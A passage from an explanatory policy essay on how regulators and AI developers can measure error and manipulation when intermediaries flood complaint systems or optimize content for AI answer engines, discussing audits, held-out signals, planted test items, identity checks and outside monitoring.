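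For AI developers this is again mostly inference. A business that resells access to a model may send thousands of people's requests through one account, so the developer sees one customer and can't tell whether a strange pattern comes from one person or many. An agency with a thousand accounts can look like a thousand separate customers. In either case, when the developer discovers a harm, it can't tell how many people were affected.

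### How to recover a clear view

Random audits are the most direct remedy. The CFPB could pick complaints at random and have investigators compare each with the lender's records and the consumer's documents. Auditing a hundred complaints would be enough to choose between the two guesses in the table, since about 3 would be genuine under the first and 42 under the second. Auditing a thousand would give the genuine share to within about three percentage points, and would cost $300,000 at an assumed $300 per investigation.

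Checking the filter for wrongful rejections takes more work when genuine complaints are rare. Under the low guess, only about 3 in every 1,000 rejected complaints would be genuine, so an audit of 1,000 would give a very rough estimate. The lender may also have lost its records, and then nobody can establish whether a complaint was genuine. An AI developer can audit answers about prices or specifications, but checking is even harder for questions on which experts disagree, such as which hot tub is best.

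A regulator can also measure errors without relying on complaints. In its 2012 study, the FTC had consumers review their own credit reports, so its estimate didn't depend on who chose to complain. Such studies are slow, and that one is now 14 years old.

An overseer can also hold back a signal and never use it for scoring. Probing can't reveal a signal that has no effect on the outcome. Google's blocked-site data was such a check until the company began using it in its ranking in 2011. An AI developer could pay a panel of ordinary users to rate answers and keep their ratings out of training. The developer would give up whatever improvement those ratings would have brought, and would be more tempted to use them as its other data got worse.

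Planted test items measure error rates directly. Volunteers could dispute both documented errors on their credit reports and entries they know to be true, while a regulator records how the bureaus respond. This would measure the two rates assumed in the table. Disputing true entries would need legal permission, because the 1996 Act forbids false statements to a bureau. An AI developer could publish pages about invented products and see which of them its engine recommends, much as Kong and colleagues did. But a test page on the open web can mislead people, and Thomas Germain's hot dog championship shows how long a planted claim can survive.

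Intermediaries sometimes introduce the markers themselves. The repeated grammatical mistake in the privacy notice let an outsider trace 30,110 complaints to a common source with almost no effort. A language model that rewords each copy would remove that clue, so this kind of detection will probably get harder.

Rules that require paid intermediaries to identify themselves fail if disclosure puts them or their clients at a disadvantage. The CFPB allows third parties to file complaints for consumers who have given permission, but a credit bureau may handle a complaint less favorably if the firm filing it discloses its role. Wen and colleagues describe the same incentive in AI answers, where firms that hide their commercial motives do better than those that buy labeled ads. They want operators to exclude or demote sources that conceal paid influence, and regulators to extend advertising rules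 to AI answers.

Wen and colleagues also consider the objection that better filters would make disclosure unnecessary. They reply that filters mainly target false or low-quality text, while much commercial optimization uses accurate text that complies with the rules. A true description of a hot tub can still crowd out a better product, and the reader cannot tell that someone paid to put it there. However, readers may distrust accurate information if it is labeled.

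In the Netherlands, AI use was thought to have increased objections to municipal property valuations. A narrow legal reform there stopped middlemen from collecting fees on certain requests. A rule like this changes what middlemen earn, so officials don't have to identify each of their submissions. It may also leave people who relied on a middleman without help.

Identity checks work best against one sender posing as many people. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the most exposed government services because it lets an agency limit how many requests each person makes. But confirming who sent a complaint doesn't show whether it is true. If 60% of spurious complaints came from real people using a template, a perfect identity check could stop at most 40% of them, well below the 90% in the table. A credit repair firm can also get past a check by asking its client for the code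 sent to their phone.

Restrictions meant to stop flooding mostly burden people with fewer resources. The credit bureaus' trade association has asked the CFPB to limit complaints from a single internet address. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center objects that many people without broadband at home file from a library. An AI developer that verified every user would have to collect sensitive data on millions of people who only wanted to ask a question, though it could verify resellers and heavy users first.

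Outsiders can audit an operator without relying on its logs. Wen and colleagues propose asking deployed engines a fixed set of questions every day for two weeks and then weekly, and recording the answers and sources. They estimate this would cost $300 or less, which a newspaper or a small charity could afford. Detecting small changes in unstable answers would cost more, and an audit from a fresh account would miss any personalization.

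An operator could make such audits more informative by reporting which sources its engine considered, not only those it cited. This would show whether a small publisher lost out at the search stage or later. Because spammers would also want this information, Wen and colleagues suggest sharing it only in aggregate or in a supervised test environment like those the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up.

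### Faults that intermediaries find

An overseer that shuts intermediaries out also loses information. In its June announcement, the CFPB blamed credit repair firms for much of the flood, but also noted that the three bureaus reported "more updates and deletions to inaccurate tradelines than in prior years". A tradeline is an account listed on a credit report. The bureaus may have deleted some accurate entries to save trouble, but others were real errors that they hadn't found on their own.

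The same is true in search and AI answers. An outside SEO specialist, not Google, uncovered the links behind J.C. Penney's rankings. GEO vendors notice when chatbots get facts about their clients wrong. A developer could invite reports of these mistakes and check a random sample of the reports before making any changes.

Vendors also have long records of live engines' answers, which outside researchers mostly lack, though these records cover only the questions that clients pay for. A vendor with a lender among its clients, for example, may have asked ChatGPT about personal loans every day for the past year. Those records would show a regulator how ChatGPT's recommendations had changed, which the regulator couldn't find out by querying it now.
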